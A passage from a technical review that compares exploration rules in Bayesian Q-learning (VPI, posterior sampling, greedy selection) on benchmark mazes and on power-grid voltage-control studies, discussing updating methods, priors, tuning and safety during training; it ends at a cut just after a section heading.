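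Dearden and colleagues ran each method ten times. They divided each run into two phases, each lasting 1,000 steps in the chain and the loop and 20,000 in the maze, and added up the undiscounted rewards in each phase. Two of the rival methods were ordinary Q-learning, one with semi-uniform exploration, which takes a random action on some steps, and the other with Boltzmann exploration. The third was interval estimation. The fourth was IEQL+, from *Exploration of Multi-State Environments* (Meuleau and Bourgine, 1999). It adds a bonus for uncertainty and passes that bonus back from state to state along with the Q-values, so an action can score well because it leads towards a poorly known part of the problem.

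### What the learners earned

The table gives the average reward in the second phase, with the standard deviation across the ten runs in brackets. "Moment" and "mixture" are the two ways of updating the posterior.

| Method | Chain | Loop | Maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling, moment | 1,894 (365) | 263 (51) | 176 (12) |
| Sampling, mixture | 1,307 (102) | 237 (84) | 122 (10) |
| VPI, moment | 2,234 (444) | 340 (92) | 660 (488) |
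| VPI, mixture | 2,417 (650) | 340 (92) | 1,100 (135) |
| IEQL+ | 2,557 (271) | 293 (1) | 253 (7) |
| Boltzmann | 1,623 (67) | 200 (0) | 1,024 (88) |
| Optimal policy | 3,677 | 400 | about 1,880 |

VPI collected more reward than sampling on every problem, in both phases and with both updating methods. The gap was widest in the maze, where, with mixture updating, VPI collected nine times as much as sampling.

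VPI's lead over the older methods was less consistent. IEQL+ beat it on the chain, although the paper's introduction calls VPI "uniformly the best approach". In the first phase, IEQL+ earned 2,344 against 1,697 for VPI with mixture updating, a clear difference. In the second phase, IEQL+ led by only 140 points, less than the standard error of the difference (about 220).

In the maze, Boltzmann exploration earned only 195 points in the first phase, against 818 for VPI. In the second phase it came within 75 points of VPI, a gap of about one and a half standard errors. VPI's advantage was therefore mainly that it found a good route thousands of steps earlier, since by the end the two were collecting flags at a similar rate.

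VPI also had the larger run-to-run variation in all twelve comparisons with sampling. The loop results show a likely reason. The paper reports a mean of 340 and a standard deviation of 91.7 for both versions of VPI, exactly the figures that would result if seven runs out of ten earned 400 and the other three earned 200. So it seems that VPI found the richer circuit in seven runs and settled permanently on the poorer one in three. Boltzmann exploration had no variation in the second phase because all ten of its runs ended on the poorer circuit. An engineer who can run the learner several times and keep the best policy would prefer VPI's results here. For someone who gets only one run, a three-in-ten chance of ending with half the available reward is a serious drawback, but still better than Boltzmann exploration's result.

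### How far to trust the comparison

Dearden and colleagues tuned each method's parameters for each problem and reported results for the best settings, so they acknowledge that the scores are probably somewhat optimistic. This tuning favours methods with more parameters, and they say the Bayesian learners have significantly more than IEQL+ or interval estimation. The most influential parameter was the variance of the prior, and wider priors usually gave better results. A learner facing a new system has no earlier runs from which to choose that variance.

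A rival method can also score low because it was poorly tuned. Strens reran semi-uniform Q-learning on the same three problems, with both the learning rate and the share of random actions declining from 0.02 to zero. It earned 1,135 in the second phase of the maze, compared with 161 in the 1998 paper, and 392 in the loop, compared with 198. Both scores are higher than those of VPI with mixture updating, although VPI was still ahead in the first phase of the maze (818 against 655). The 1998 results are therefore weak evidence that VPI beats well-tuned random exploration, but better evidence of how VPI compares with sampling, because those two learners used the same distributions and updating.

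A more serious gap is that Dearden and colleagues defined greedy selection but did not test it. The VPI score often leads to the greedy choice, so without results for a greedy learner, we can't tell how much of VPI's success came from the value of information and how much from the Bayesian estimates it uses.

Eight years later, Poupart, Vlassis and colleagues (2006) tested a greedy learner on the chain in *An Analytic Solution to Discrete Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*. They gave it a distribution over the chain's dynamics and had it solve the average model before every action. Over 500 runs it earned an average of 3,078 in its first 1,000 steps, more than any method earned in either phase in 1998. But this learner was given the rewards in advance, including the 10 at the far end, and its uniform prior treated all five states as equally likely to follow any action. Under that prior, the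 reward at the far end seemed easy to reach from the start, so a greedy learner would act to reach it.

Poupart and colleagues also varied how much the learner knew about the dynamics. When it knew everything except a single slip probability common to both actions, greedy selection earned 3,642, practically the optimum. Both actions are then equally informative about the slip probability, so there is no reason to explore. When each action had its own unknown slip probability, greedy selection earned 3,257, because experience with one action no longer helped to predict the other. Planning for what the learner might discover was not always better. BEETLE, their algorithm for approximating the Bayes-optimal plan, earned only 1,754 when the dynamics were fully unknown. They attribute this to the difficulty of computing, before any data arrive, one policy that suits every possible model.

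### Why sampling fell behind

With mixture updating, sampling scored 1,307 in the second phase of the chain, almost exactly what choosing actions by coin flip would score. A likely explanation is that it drew new values at every step from posteriors that were still wide compared with the differences in value between actions.

In a large problem those differences are small. Suppose the value of a square in the maze is 10 and the discount factor is 0.99. A step in the wrong direction usually adds two steps, one out and one back, which lowers the value by about 2 per cent, or 0.2. If the posterior standard deviation of each action's value is 1, a sampling learner chooses the right direction over the wrong one only 56 per cent of the time. It therefore wanders, and to learn which direction is better, it must shrink the standard deviation well below 0.2 in a great many states.

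Given the same beliefs, the VPI rule instead always takes the action with the higher mean when the two actions have equal standard deviations. Each action is then the same distance from the point at which the choice would change, so both receive the same VPI. The rule departs from this choice only when one action is more uncertain than the other. A slight preference can therefore keep the learner going in one direction for many steps.

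The posterior sampling method that did badly in 1998 drew a separate Q-value for each action at each step. Strens instead drew a complete model of the problem, solved it, and followed the resulting policy until the learner was back at the start (or, in the maze, for at most 24 steps). In the second phase this learner earned 3,611 in the chain, 397.5 in the loop and 1,763 in the maze, far more than VPI had earned in 1998. It was slightly behind VPI only in the first phase of the maze, with 750 against 818. The comparison is imperfect because Strens's learner built a model and knew in advance which squares of the maze adjoin each other, but it does show that posterior sampling is not inherently slow to learn.

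### Moment and mixture updating

The table also shows a difference between the two ways of updating. Let $r$ be the reward the learner has just received and $R'$ the unknown return from the next state onwards, assuming that the learner takes the action with the highest posterior mean in that state. The learner already has a distribution for $R'$, which the two methods use differently in place of an observation.

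*Moment updating* works out the mean and the mean square of $r + \gamma R'$:

$$M_1 = r + \gamma E[R'], \qquad M_2 = E\left[(r + \gamma R')^2\right]$$

It then updates the four stored numbers as though one real return with these moments had arrived:

$$\mu_0 \leftarrow \frac{\lambda\mu_0 + M_1}{\lambda + 1}, \quad \lambda \leftarrow \lambda + 1, \quad \alpha \leftarrow \alpha + \tfrac12, \quad \beta \leftarrow \beta + \tfrac12\left(M_2 - M_1^2\right) + \frac{\lambda(M_1 - \mu_0)^2}{2(\lambda+1)}$$

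The learner's uncertainty about $R'$ affects the update only through $M_2 - M_1^2$, which equals $\gamma^2$ times the variance of $R'$ and increases $\beta$. A larger $\beta$ means a higher estimate of the noise in returns. But $\lambda$, which acts as a count of observations, also rises by 1, even though the learner has observed no return. The posterior variance is $\beta/(\lambda(\alpha-1))$. The ratio of $\beta$ to $\alpha$ levels off because both grow at the same pace, while $\lambda$ keeps rising, so the variance shrinks towards zero.

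To see the size of the error, suppose that the mean return from the next state has a posterior standard deviation of 30 and that individual returns vary around that mean with a standard deviation of 30. The variance of $R'$ is then 900 + 900 = 1,800. Suppose the learner then makes the same transition 100 times without learning more about the best action in the next state, perhaps because it tries other actions there. With $\gamma = 0.9$, moment updating reduces the standard deviation of the current Q-value to about 3.8. But that Q-value depends on 0.9 times the next state's mean return, which still has a standard deviation of 30, so its standard deviation should be at least 27. The learner is about seven times too confident, which is why it can settle early on a poor policy.

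Dearden and colleagues mention a makeshift remedy, exponential forgetting, which slightly reduces the weight of all earlier data at every update. Their fuller solution is *mixture updating*. For each value $x$ that $R'$ might take, the learner computes the posterior it would have if $x$ were the real return, and it averages these posteriors in proportion to the probability of $x$:

$$p_{\text{mix}}(\mu, \tau) = \int p(\mu, \tau \mid r + \gamma x)\; p(R' = x)\, dx$$

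Here $\mu$ is the mean return and $\tau$ is its precision. The result is no longer a normal-gamma distribution, so the learner replaces it with the closest normal-gamma distribution.

Mixture updating is more cautious because, under Bayes' rule, a learner that averages its posteriors over its own predictions of the data gets its prior back. If the next state's distribution implies just what the learner already expected of the current action, the update changes nothing, however often the learner repeats the transition. The estimate becomes more certain only when the next state's distribution is more precise than that expectation. New information therefore enters where the rewards are and spreads backwards to earlier states.

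The wider posteriors of mixture updating raised VPI's second-phase reward in the maze from 660 to 1,100. The deviation of 488 under moment updating suggests that some runs found a good policy while others settled early on a poor one. With sampling, mixture updating did worse than moment updating on all three problems in the second phase. Posteriors that stay wide keep a sampling learner exploring, so the overly narrow posteriors of moment updating may have helped it. The best updating method therefore depends on the rule that selects the actions.

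### What the theorems guarantee

Dearden and colleagues prove that, under moment updating, if the learner tries every action in every state infinitely often, the posterior means converge to the true Q-values and the posterior variances converge to zero. Together, these results imply that the learner ends up following an optimal policy.

The first result rests on the standard proof for ordinary Q-learning. The update of the mean can also be written as

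$$\mu_0 \leftarrow \mu_0 + \frac{1}{\lambda+1}\,(M_1 - \mu_0)$$

which is the Q-learning update with a learning rate of $1/(\lambda+1)$. Because $\lambda$ rises by 1 at each visit, the learning rates follow the series 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on (for a starting value of 1). The standard proof requires that the rates add up to infinity, so that the learner can correct an initial error of any size, and that their squares have a finite sum, so that the noise dies away. This series meets both requirements.

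The remaining condition is that the learner tries every action infinitely often. Sampling meets it because no new data narrow the posterior of a neglected action, so the action's chance of producing the highest draw does not shrink to zero.

The VPI rule has no such randomness. If the beliefs about the actions in a state do not change, the learner makes the same choice at every later visit and never returns to an action it has rejected, even one that may be the best. Dearden and colleagues say that VPI can starve an action in this way, and the three apparent failures in the loop are consistent with this. They point out that choosing actions at random, with Boltzmann probabilities based on the VPI scores, would restore the guarantee, but they did not include such a learner in the experiments.

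The convergence of the means under mixture updating is only a conjecture. The guarantee therefore covers sampling with moment updating, which earned 176 points in the second phase of the maze, but not VPI with mixture updating, which earned 1,100. These results are consistent because the theorems describe what happens after unlimited experience, without specifying how long it takes. A learner guaranteed to find the best policy eventually can still earn very little in 40,000 steps.

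### Sampling whole models

The 1998 learners had to repeat a path many times before a reward at its end affected the estimates at its beginning. In 1999 Dearden and colleagues removed this obstacle by giving the learner a distribution over models. For each state and action, it counts how often each next state and each reward has followed. With a Dirichlet prior, which amounts to starting every count at some positive number $\alpha_i$, the predicted probability of outcome $i$ after $N_i$ occurrences is

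$$\frac{\alpha_i + N_i}{\sum_j (\alpha_j + N_j)}$$

The learner draws a complete model from the posterior by drawing one set of probabilities for each state-action pair. Solving that model gives Q-values that are consistent with one another, unlike Q-values drawn separately from the 1998 distributions.

A learner with a plain Dirichlet prior improves its predictions slowly when there are many states. In a maze of 18 squares, if every count starts at 1 and a move succeeds in nine of its first ten tries, the learner predicts success with probability (1 + 9)/(18 + 10), or 36 per cent, because more than half of the probability is still on squares that the move has never reached. Dearden and colleagues therefore also used a "sparse" version of the prior, which assumes that only a few next states are possible and reserves some probability for one not yet seen.

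These learners used the sampled models only to compute VPI, and the 1999 study did not test posterior sampling as a rule for action. It compared several ways of keeping the set of sampled models up to date:

- *Global sampling* draws new models and solves them afresh. It performed best in the larger of the two test mazes, which had 56 states.
- *Importance sampling* keeps the old models and gives more weight to those that predicted the latest transition well. It ran about twice as fast as global sampling, but it converged late and in some runs not at all.
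- *Repair* redraws only the probabilities for the action just taken and then corrects the Q-values that depend on them. It needed about a tenth of the computation of global sampling.

With only 20 sampled models, the learner failed to find the best route in two runs out of ten. Replacing each sampled value with a narrow bell curve (kernel smoothing) worked very well. It gives some probability to values between and just beyond the samples, so an action's estimated VPI does not drop to zero just because it is not the best action in any of the 20 models. Fitting a single normal distribution to all the samples worked less well, and that learner was still exploring after 1,500 steps, when the others had settled. Q-values depend on the best of several later actions, which skews their distribution upwards, and a normal curve cannot represent this skew.

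### The maze with a trap

The smaller maze had 18 states. The learner earned 1 point for carrying a flag to the goal and lost 10 whenever it entered a trap. Dearden and colleagues compared their VPI learners with prioritized sweeping, a model-based method that Moore and Atkeson introduced in *Memory-based Reinforcement Learning* to make better use of limited computing time. After each step, prioritized sweeping starts by updating the states whose values the new information is likely to change most. Over ten runs, all the VPI learners earned more on average than prioritized sweeping, except those that used very few sampled models.

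Dearden and colleagues attribute the difference to the trap. Moore and Atkeson's learner explores by "optimism in the face of uncertainty", assuming that an action it has seldom tried leads to a high reward. It drops this assumption after a fixed number of trials, $T_{\text{bored}}$, whatever their results. If two squares border the trap and $T_{\text{bored}}$ is 5, the learner tries to step into the trap ten times. On average it succeeds nine times and loses 90 points, while a delivered flag earns 1.

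The value the VPI learner assigns to exploring the trap depends on the rewards it has received there. Suppose the possible rewards are −10, 0 and 1, and the learner starts with a count of 1 for each. Before any visit, the probability that the trap's average reward is positive is 1/11, or 9 per cent. After one visit with a reward of −10 it is 1/121, and after two it is 1/1,331. The exact average is still uncertain, but it is very unlikely to be high enough to make the trap worth entering, so the value of further information is close to zero.

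This is an advantage over an optimistic rule wherever mistakes are harmful. But it would not distinguish VPI from greedy selection, because a greedy learner would also avoid the trap once its average estimate for it fell below that of another route. The study did not include a greedy learner.

The result also does not show that VPI is safe. The learner discovered the trap by entering it, and VPI may even have drawn it there, since an untried square could turn out to be valuable. The learner can also make up a loss of 10 points later, which it could not do after an irreversible failure. The study plotted discounted reward and did not count visits to the trap, so it gives no rate of constraint violations.

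Even a learner that knows the trap perfectly will sometimes fall into it. If sideways slips are equally likely in either direction, walking past the trap carries a 5 per cent risk of entering it, an expected loss of 0.5 points. A learner that maximises expected reward accepts that risk whenever a detour would reduce its expected reward by more.

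## Keeping power-grid voltage within limits

Sahu and Davis directly compared greedy selection, posterior sampling and VPI on one simulated voltage-control problem. The 1998 tests did not include greedy selection. The voltage-control results favour VPI, but the evidence is weaker than that from the 1998 maze tests.

### The grid and the task

The main test grid is the WSCC 9-bus system, a small standard model with three generators. Sahu and Davis also used a 14-bus system. A generator holds the voltage at its own terminals near a set-point by adjusting its supply of reactive power, the part of alternating-current power that does no net work but strongly affects voltage. The voltage at the other buses depends on all three set-points and on the load. The controller therefore chooses a combination of set-points, and a change that raises one bus into the band of 0.95 to 1.05 may push another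 above it. Each bus outside the band subtracts 100 from the reward of 50, so two such buses give −150.

Sahu and Davis sort the voltages into discrete levels so that the learner can keep a separate posterior for each combination of state and action. But the learner then treats all voltages in a level as the same state. If a level runs from 0.90 to 0.95, a small rise in the set-point brings a bus at 0.945 within limits but leaves one at 0.905 too low. Some of the apparent noise in the learner's returns therefore comes from voltage differences within a level. The mix of voltages within a level also depends on the learner's earlier actions, so the apparent value of an action can drift as the policy changes.

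A table of this kind grows quickly. The paper's count of the available actions appears to contain a misprint, but an example shows the scale. With five settings for each of three generators, there are 5³ = 125 joint actions. If the controller classes each of nine buses only as low, inside or high, there are 3⁹ = 19,683 states, and so about 2.5 million Q-values. A run of 4,000 episodes with ten steps each would supply 40,000 observations, which could cover at most 1.6 per cent of the state-action pairs. The real grid reaches far fewer states because neighbouring voltages rise and fall together. Even so, many estimates would be close to the prior at the end of such a run.

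### False sensor readings

The controller also has to cope with an attacker who falsifies some of the readings. Sahu and Davis therefore treat the task as a partially observable Markov decision process, in which the learner sees only a reading $z$ and has to infer the true state. The standard method is to keep a probability $b(s)$ for each possible state and to update it after every action:

$$b'(s') \propto P(z \mid s') \sum_s P(s' \mid s, a)\, b(s)$$

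Suppose a controller assigns a 30 per cent probability to a bus being below the voltage band, then receives a reading inside the band. The probability that the bus is low falls to 4.5 per cent if one reading in ten is false, but only to 22 per cent if four in ten are false.

A learner that took each reading as the true state would instead average returns from different states. In the one-bus example, leaving the set-point alone is worth −17.1 when the bus is at 0.94 and 50 when it is at 0.97. If the bus is really at 0.97 one time in five when the sensor shows 0.94, the average return settles near 0.8 × (−17.1) + 0.2 × 50 = −3.7. The estimate becomes more certain with more data, so when the attack stops, the learner has a precise but wrong value in place of −17.1. No exploration rule can correct this, because the posterior variance shrinks as usual.

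The three rules also do not account for the value of detecting false readings. A controller could change a set-point slightly and watch whether the reading responds, which would help to expose a falsified sensor. VPI, as Dearden and colleagues defined it, measures the value of learning an action's Q-value but does not include the value of finding out which state the grid is in.

### Fitting the Q-value distributions

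Bayesian Q-learning updates four stored numbers by formula. Sahu and Davis instead fitted their posteriors by *variational inference*, which chooses a convenient family of distributions, such as the normal, and searches for the member closest to the true posterior. For unknown quantities $\theta$, data $D$ and a candidate distribution $q$, the search maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_q\left[\log p(D \mid \theta)\right] - \mathrm{KL}\bigl(q(\theta)\,\|\,p(\theta)\bigr)$$

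The first term is higher when $q$ puts more probability on values that explain the data. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much $q$ differs from the prior. Maximising the difference between the two terms is equivalent to minimising the divergence between $q$ and the true posterior, but avoids the integral that makes the true posterior hard to compute.

The approximation is exact when the true posterior belongs to the chosen family. For the eight episodes in the one-bus example, a normal family would give the same mean of 32.2 and standard deviation of 10 as the direct formula. The approximation becomes too narrow when it treats correlated quantities as independent. If two unknowns have a joint normal posterior with correlation $\rho$, the best independent approximation gets both means right but multiplies each standard deviation by $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$, so a correlation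 of 0.8 reduces a standard deviation of 10 to 6.

An error of this size affects the three rules differently. For example, a rival action might have a mean 10 points below that of an action whose value is known. Greedy selection ignores the standard deviation, so its choice does not change. Sampling tries the rival on 16 per cent of visits if the standard deviation is 10, and on 5 per cent if it is 6. The rival's VPI drops from 0.83 to 0.12, about a seventh of its correct value. The quality of the fit could therefore affect a comparison between the rules as much as the rules themselves do. Sahu and Davis plot posterior means, which do not show whether the standard deviations are right.

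### What happened under each rule

Sahu and Davis examined the learned values after 1,000 and 4,000 episodes, together with the length of the episodes.

Posterior sampling explored the states and actions well, but its values varied more than those of the other rules and its episodes did not get shorter. This agrees with the 1998 maze results, where a fresh draw at every step kept the learner from following a plan for long. A sampling learner can have good estimates and still act on bad draws, so a fair test of what it learned would freeze the estimates after 4,000 episodes and measure how quickly the greedy policy based on them restores the voltage.

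Greedy selection shortened the episodes, but its high Q-values kept rising and its low ones kept falling, so Sahu and Davis distrust the Q-values.

Growth in both directions is a weak reason to distrust the Q-value estimates. The true values in the one-bus example are 36.6 and −17.1, so a learner that starts both estimates at zero has to raise one and lower the other. A better check is whether the estimates exceed the limits set by the rewards. If an episode ends as soon as every bus is inside the band, only its last reward is positive, and no Q-value can exceed 50. If the controller keeps collecting 50 at every step, the ceiling at a discount factor of 0.9 is 50/(1 − 0.9) = 500. The check shows only that estimates above the relevant ceiling are wrong.

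One known cause of overestimation is that the learner values the next state by its best action, and the highest of several noisy estimates is usually too high. With ten actions all truly worth 0, and independent errors with a standard deviation of 10, the highest estimate averages 15.4. The Bellman equation then passes this error back to earlier states. But this affects any learner that values the next state in this way, so it would not by itself explain why the greedy values looked worse than the others.

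VPI shortened the episodes with less variance in the learned values, and Sahu and Davis chose it for the work that followed. VPI and greedy selection gave similar episode lengths, as one would expect, since the VPI score leads to the greedy choice much of the time. The case for VPI over greedy selection therefore depends mostly on the smoother values. That advantage is doubtful, because a learner that had learned nothing would have the smoothest values, with every estimate still equal to the prior mean.

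### Lock-in was suspected, not shown

The voltage study gives reason to suspect, but does not show, that greedy selection locked in, meaning that it settled permanently on inferior actions. The reward also makes lock-in less likely in this task than in many others.

Suppose the prior mean of every action is zero and one bus is outside the voltage band. An action that usually fails to bring the bus back earns −50 most of the time, so its estimated value falls below zero and the greedy learner switches to an untried action.

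The search ends when the learner finds an action with a positive value, which in the one-bus example is any action that restores the voltage more than half the time. A learner could therefore settle on an action that works six times in ten (value 15.6) and never try one that works nine times in ten (value 44.0). Its episodes would then average 1.67 steps instead of 1.11. If its first actions had worked one time in five, its early episodes would have averaged about five steps, and the plot would show a large improvement even though the learner had missed the best action.

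Shorter episodes therefore do not rule out lock-in, and growing values do not reveal it, but two tests would. Because the grid is simulated, a researcher could try every joint set-point from a sample of states and compare the best one with the learner's choice. Alternatively, the researcher could make the learner retake its rejected actions after 4,000 episodes. Lock-in would be clear if some of those actions returned more than the learner had estimated and more than its preferred action.

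### The prior may matter as much as the rule

Sahu and Davis also found that the learner did better with a good prior than with a bad one. The quality of the prior may matter as much as the choice of selection rule. Part of the comparison between rules appears to have used the bad prior, in which case the ranking may partly reflect how well each rule recovers from a bad prior.

The more confident a bad prior is, the longer it does harm. Suppose the prior mean for raising the set-point is −50, while real returns average 36.6 with a standard deviation of 30. If the prior standard deviation is also 30, the prior has the weight of one episode, and the posterior mean turns positive on the second trial. If it is 10, the prior has the weight of nine episodes, and the posterior mean turns positive only on the thirteenth trial. With 125 joint actions in each state, correcting a confident but wrong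 prior would take most of a 4,000-episode run.

In recent grid studies, performance also depends on what the learner knows at the start, though none of the studies described here uses a Bayesian prior over Q-values. In *Two-Stage Active Distribution Network Voltage Control via LLM-RL Collaboration* (2026), a language model sets transformer taps and capacitors a day ahead, and a reinforcement learner then adjusts the reactive power of solar inverters every 15 minutes. Without pretraining, the learner converged more slowly on a 33-bus grid and settled on a worse policy on a 141-bus grid. The study used three seeds and plotted error bands.

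However, the comparison exaggerates the benefit. Pretraining took 1,500 episodes on the smaller grid and 2,500 on the larger, while fine-tuning took 150 and 200, so the pretrained learner had more than ten times as much experience as the untrained one. Fine-tuning also started at a tenth of pretraining's initial learning rate. The untrained learner probably had to start at this low rate too, in which case it may have done poorly on the larger grid only because training ended before it could learn enough.

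Before any improvement from feedback, the language model's day-ahead schedules were better than those of a reinforcement learner given the same task, which showed no obvious improvement during training. The language model started with general knowledge of grid operation, such as lowering the transformer tap when solar output is high, while the reinforcement learner had to learn this from a single reward number.

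A prior can also limit which actions the learner considers. Dogoulis and Cordy (2026), in *Risk Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control*, study the related problem of reconnecting lines and substations to prevent overloads. They train a neural network on simulated outcomes to predict the heaviest line loading after each action. Their prior weights each action $a$ in proportion to $e^{-\text{risk}(a)/\tau}$, so a smaller $\tau$ concentrates the weight on the actions that appear safest. The learner chooses only among the $K$ actions with the lowest predicted risk.

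On a 14-substation grid with 209 actions, this learner kept the grid running for an average of 2,017 steps, compared with 1,679 for proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard method that improves a policy through small updates. On a 36-substation grid with 66,978 actions, the learner chose from 512 candidate actions at a time and earned 24 per cent more reward than PPO. It reached 94.6 per cent of the reward of a controller that simulated every candidate action one step ahead, in about one two-hundredth of the computing time.

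These gains come from extra information as well as better exploration, because the risk network learned from simulations that PPO did not have. Dogoulis and Cordy freeze the risk network before the policy starts to learn. If the network wrongly ranks the best action 513th in some state, the learner never takes it there, however much experience it gains. A true Bayesian prior can avoid this weakness by giving every possibility some probability, since a Bayesian learner can recover from a low prior probability but not from zero.

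Even simple knowledge of the reward can help. *Wide-Area Feedback Control for Renewables-Heavy Power Systems* (2025) uses the negative of a quadratic cost as its reward, so the true values are never positive. It starts the learner's value estimates as a negative definite quadratic function, which is also never positive, to stabilise and speed up learning.

### How far to trust the ranking

Sahu and Davis compare the selection rules for voltage control in plots, without repeated seeds or error bars, so a reader cannot tell whether a different seed would reverse the ranking. The captions and the main text also rank the rules differently. The printed VPI gain formula contains a misprint. The program may have used the correct version, but readers cannot reproduce the result from the printed one.

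The study's comparison with a deep Q-network does not help to rank the exploration rules. The deep Q-network represents values with a neural network instead of a table, and it explores by taking a random action on some steps (the epsilon-greedy method). Any gap in performance between it and the Bayesian learners could come from either difference.

Sahu and Davis also did not count voltage violations during learning. Episode length is a rough substitute. If an episode starts with a bus outside the band and ends when all are inside, every step before the last has a violation, so shorter episodes mean less time outside the limits. But episode length does not show whether the learner caused more violations along the way. A controller that goes from one low bus to three before restoring them all can take as many steps as one that never adds a violation, although their rewards would be −250 and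 −50 on the step where they differ. Summing these rewards separately for each rule would have been more informative than episode length.

In the runs that Sahu and Davis plotted for this small grid, episodes became shorter with experience under greedy selection and VPI, but not under step-by-step sampling. The evidence is too limited to establish that VPI is better than greedy selection.

### Uncertainty as a guide to exploration

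More recent voltage studies use much larger grids and neural networks. *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (Zhang, 2026) comes closest to Sahu and Davis's question, but its method uses an uncertainty bonus rather than VPI.

Zhang trains several networks, each of which predicts a whole distribution of returns for an action, and makes repeated predictions with random parts of each network switched off. The average variance *within* these distributions measures aleatoric uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty is the disagreement *between* them:

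$$U = \frac{W_2(P_1, \bar P)^2 + W_2(P_2, \bar P)^2 + \dots + W_2(P_B, \bar P)^2}{B}$$

Here $P_1, \dots, P_B$ are the predicted distributions for one state and action, $\bar P$ is the distribution obtained by averaging their quantiles, and $W_2$ is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability must move to turn one distribution into another. If the distributions have the same shape and differ only in their means, $U$ is the variance of those means. During training the learner considers a set of feasible actions near its current policy and takes the one that maximizes mean return plus $\alpha U$.

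Because $U$ is a variance, doubling every reward would double the mean returns but quadruple the bonus. Zhang therefore adjusts $\alpha$ to keep the bonus at a chosen fraction of the estimated return, and lowers that fraction as training proceeds. Like other rules that use an uncertainty bonus, this one can still favour an action even when learning its true value could not change the decision.

The larger test grid has 907 buses, and the learner controls its generators, batteries, capacitors and a transformer. The learner achieved a better final reward and a lower long-term constraint cost than six other learning methods, including a deep Q-network that explores by posterior sampling. The deep Q-network also differs from the learner in architecture, so its worse result can't be attributed to sampling alone. Varying $\alpha$ gives more direct evidence. When the bonus was too small, the learner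 explored too little, and when it was too large, the learner was slower to use what it had found. An intermediate setting gave the best balance of reward and constraint cost.

Zhang also compared the bonus with fixed random noise over repeated runs. The learner with the bonus visited more distinct operating conditions, and a larger share of them involved no voltage or loading violation. Seeking unfamiliar conditions did not make violations more frequent, probably because the estimated return already includes a penalty for them, so the bonus steers the learner towards unfamiliar actions that it does not expect to be harmful.

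The size of that penalty must also be chosen. When Zhang raised the weight on voltage violations relative to line loading from 0.75 to 2, the measured voltage violation fell by about two-thirds, from 0.0071 to 0.0023, while the loading violation rose from 3.2 to 9.1. Results varied widely between runs, but the direction of both changes is clear. Measuring voltage alone would have missed the heavier loading of the lines.

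The same uncertainty estimate can serve as a warning after training. When $U$ exceeds a threshold, Zhang's method hands control to a conventional optimiser that uses a model of the grid. At one threshold, the optimiser took over in 75.8 per cent of test episodes and removed 94.0 per cent of the excess constraint cost in critical states. At a higher threshold, the figures were 61.5 and 88.0 per cent. The estimate identifies risky cases, but the learner kept control in only a minority of episodes at either threshold.

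### Counting violations while the learner explores

In *A Human-AI Teaming Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Voltage Regulation*, Akter and Nazaripouya (2026) track the percentage of voltage readings outside 0.95 to 1.05 throughout training on a modified 13-node feeder, a measurement that Sahu and Davis left out. One of their learners uses PPO and another uses soft actor-critic (SAC), which adds a reward for randomness in the policy. SAC's random choices resemble Boltzmann exploration and likewise ignore how often the learner has tried each action.

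PPO had the most voltage violations at the start and continued to have a noticeable number. SAC reduced violations faster but still had occasional ones. A third learner added a penalty that rises while violations continue and eases as they approach an allowed level. This reduced violations further, but such a penalty cannot prevent the early ones because it rises only in response to violations.

The fourth learner checks each proposed action in a power-flow simulation before carrying it out. If the simulation predicts a violation, a correction module switches capacitors or adjusts battery power until the predicted voltages are acceptable or it reaches its attempt limit. The "human" guidance in the title refers to this module, which imitates an operator. Violations during training quickly fell almost to zero, but the reward was slightly lower.

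Akter and Nazaripouya then tested the trained policies without any correction, over 50 episodes of 24 steps.

| Learner | Readings outside the band | Largest deviation from 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 2.82% | 0.075 |
| SAC | 0.49% | 0.058 |
| SAC with adaptive penalty | 0.41% | 0.061 |
| Rule-based correction in training | 0.36% | 0.057 |
| Previewed correction and adaptive penalty | 0.00% | 0.049 |

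Adding the adaptive penalty to SAC slightly reduced the number of violations but increased the worst deviation. The exact percentages match 222 violations in 45,600 voltage readings for SAC and 185 with the penalty. This small difference may be chance, because readings taken at the same moment are closely related and the test used one random seed for all methods. The difference between PPO and the corrected learner is much less likely to be chance.

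The result also depends on a simulator that matches the grid. In the experiment, the preview and the environment used the same power-flow program, so the predicted effect of an action matched its actual effect. On a live feeder, an unsafe action could pass the preview if the model were inaccurate or a sensor reading were falsified.

*Real-Time Defense Against Coordinated Cyber-Physical Attacks* (2025) describes a paradox in correcting unsafe actions. If an external correction always removes violations, the policy never learns to respect the limits itself, but without the correction it violates them early in training. The paper's method blends the correction with the learner's own choices in proportions that change over training. Akter and Nazaripouya instead store both the rejected action and its replacement, and assign the rejected one a lower reward. The learner thus gets data about an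 unsafe action without carrying it out. This would also let a greedy learner test actions it had stopped choosing.

Limiting the range of actions is a cruder precaution. *Wide-Area Feedback Control for Renewables-Heavy Power Systems* restricts voltage set-points to within 5 per cent of nominal, because unbounded random actions would destabilise the simulated grid and might prevent an episode from starting. This keeps the generators' targets within the usual band but does not ensure that the voltage at a distant, heavily loaded bus stays above 0.95 per unit.

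In *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Microgrid Voltage Regulation*, Yang and Zhu avoid live exploration by learning from historical data and keeping the policy close to the recorded actions. This removes the risk of harmful trials during learning, but the learner can discover little about actions that past operators never took. Because the data are fixed, the same gaps would limit greedy selection, sampling and VPI.

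A low violation count can also reflect an easy test. In *PowerZooJax* (2026), a set of simulated power-system tasks, every method had zero or almost zero voltage violations under normal conditions, including a baseline that took no control action. No bus voltage rose above 1.0, so the task never tested overvoltage. Differences appeared only when the permitted voltage band was narrowed. The uncontrolled grid then spent 8.73 steps per episode in violation, compared with 5.97 for a simple controller that responds to local voltage and 4.91 for a version of PPO with several learners. A variant with an explicit constraint penalty did worse than the simple controller, at 7.94. Without the uncontrolled baseline, a reader could have credited the learners for the lack of violations under normal conditions.

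## Exploration that pays off only after several steps

Some exploration takes a series of actions, none of which looks worthwhile on its own. In *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions*, Osband, Van Roy and colleagues (2017) call a method "deep" if it accounts for both what an action reveals immediately and what it will allow the learner to find out later. They argue that without deep exploration, the number of episodes needed to learn can grow exponentially with the number of states, or learning can fail altogether.

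### One draw per step or one per episode

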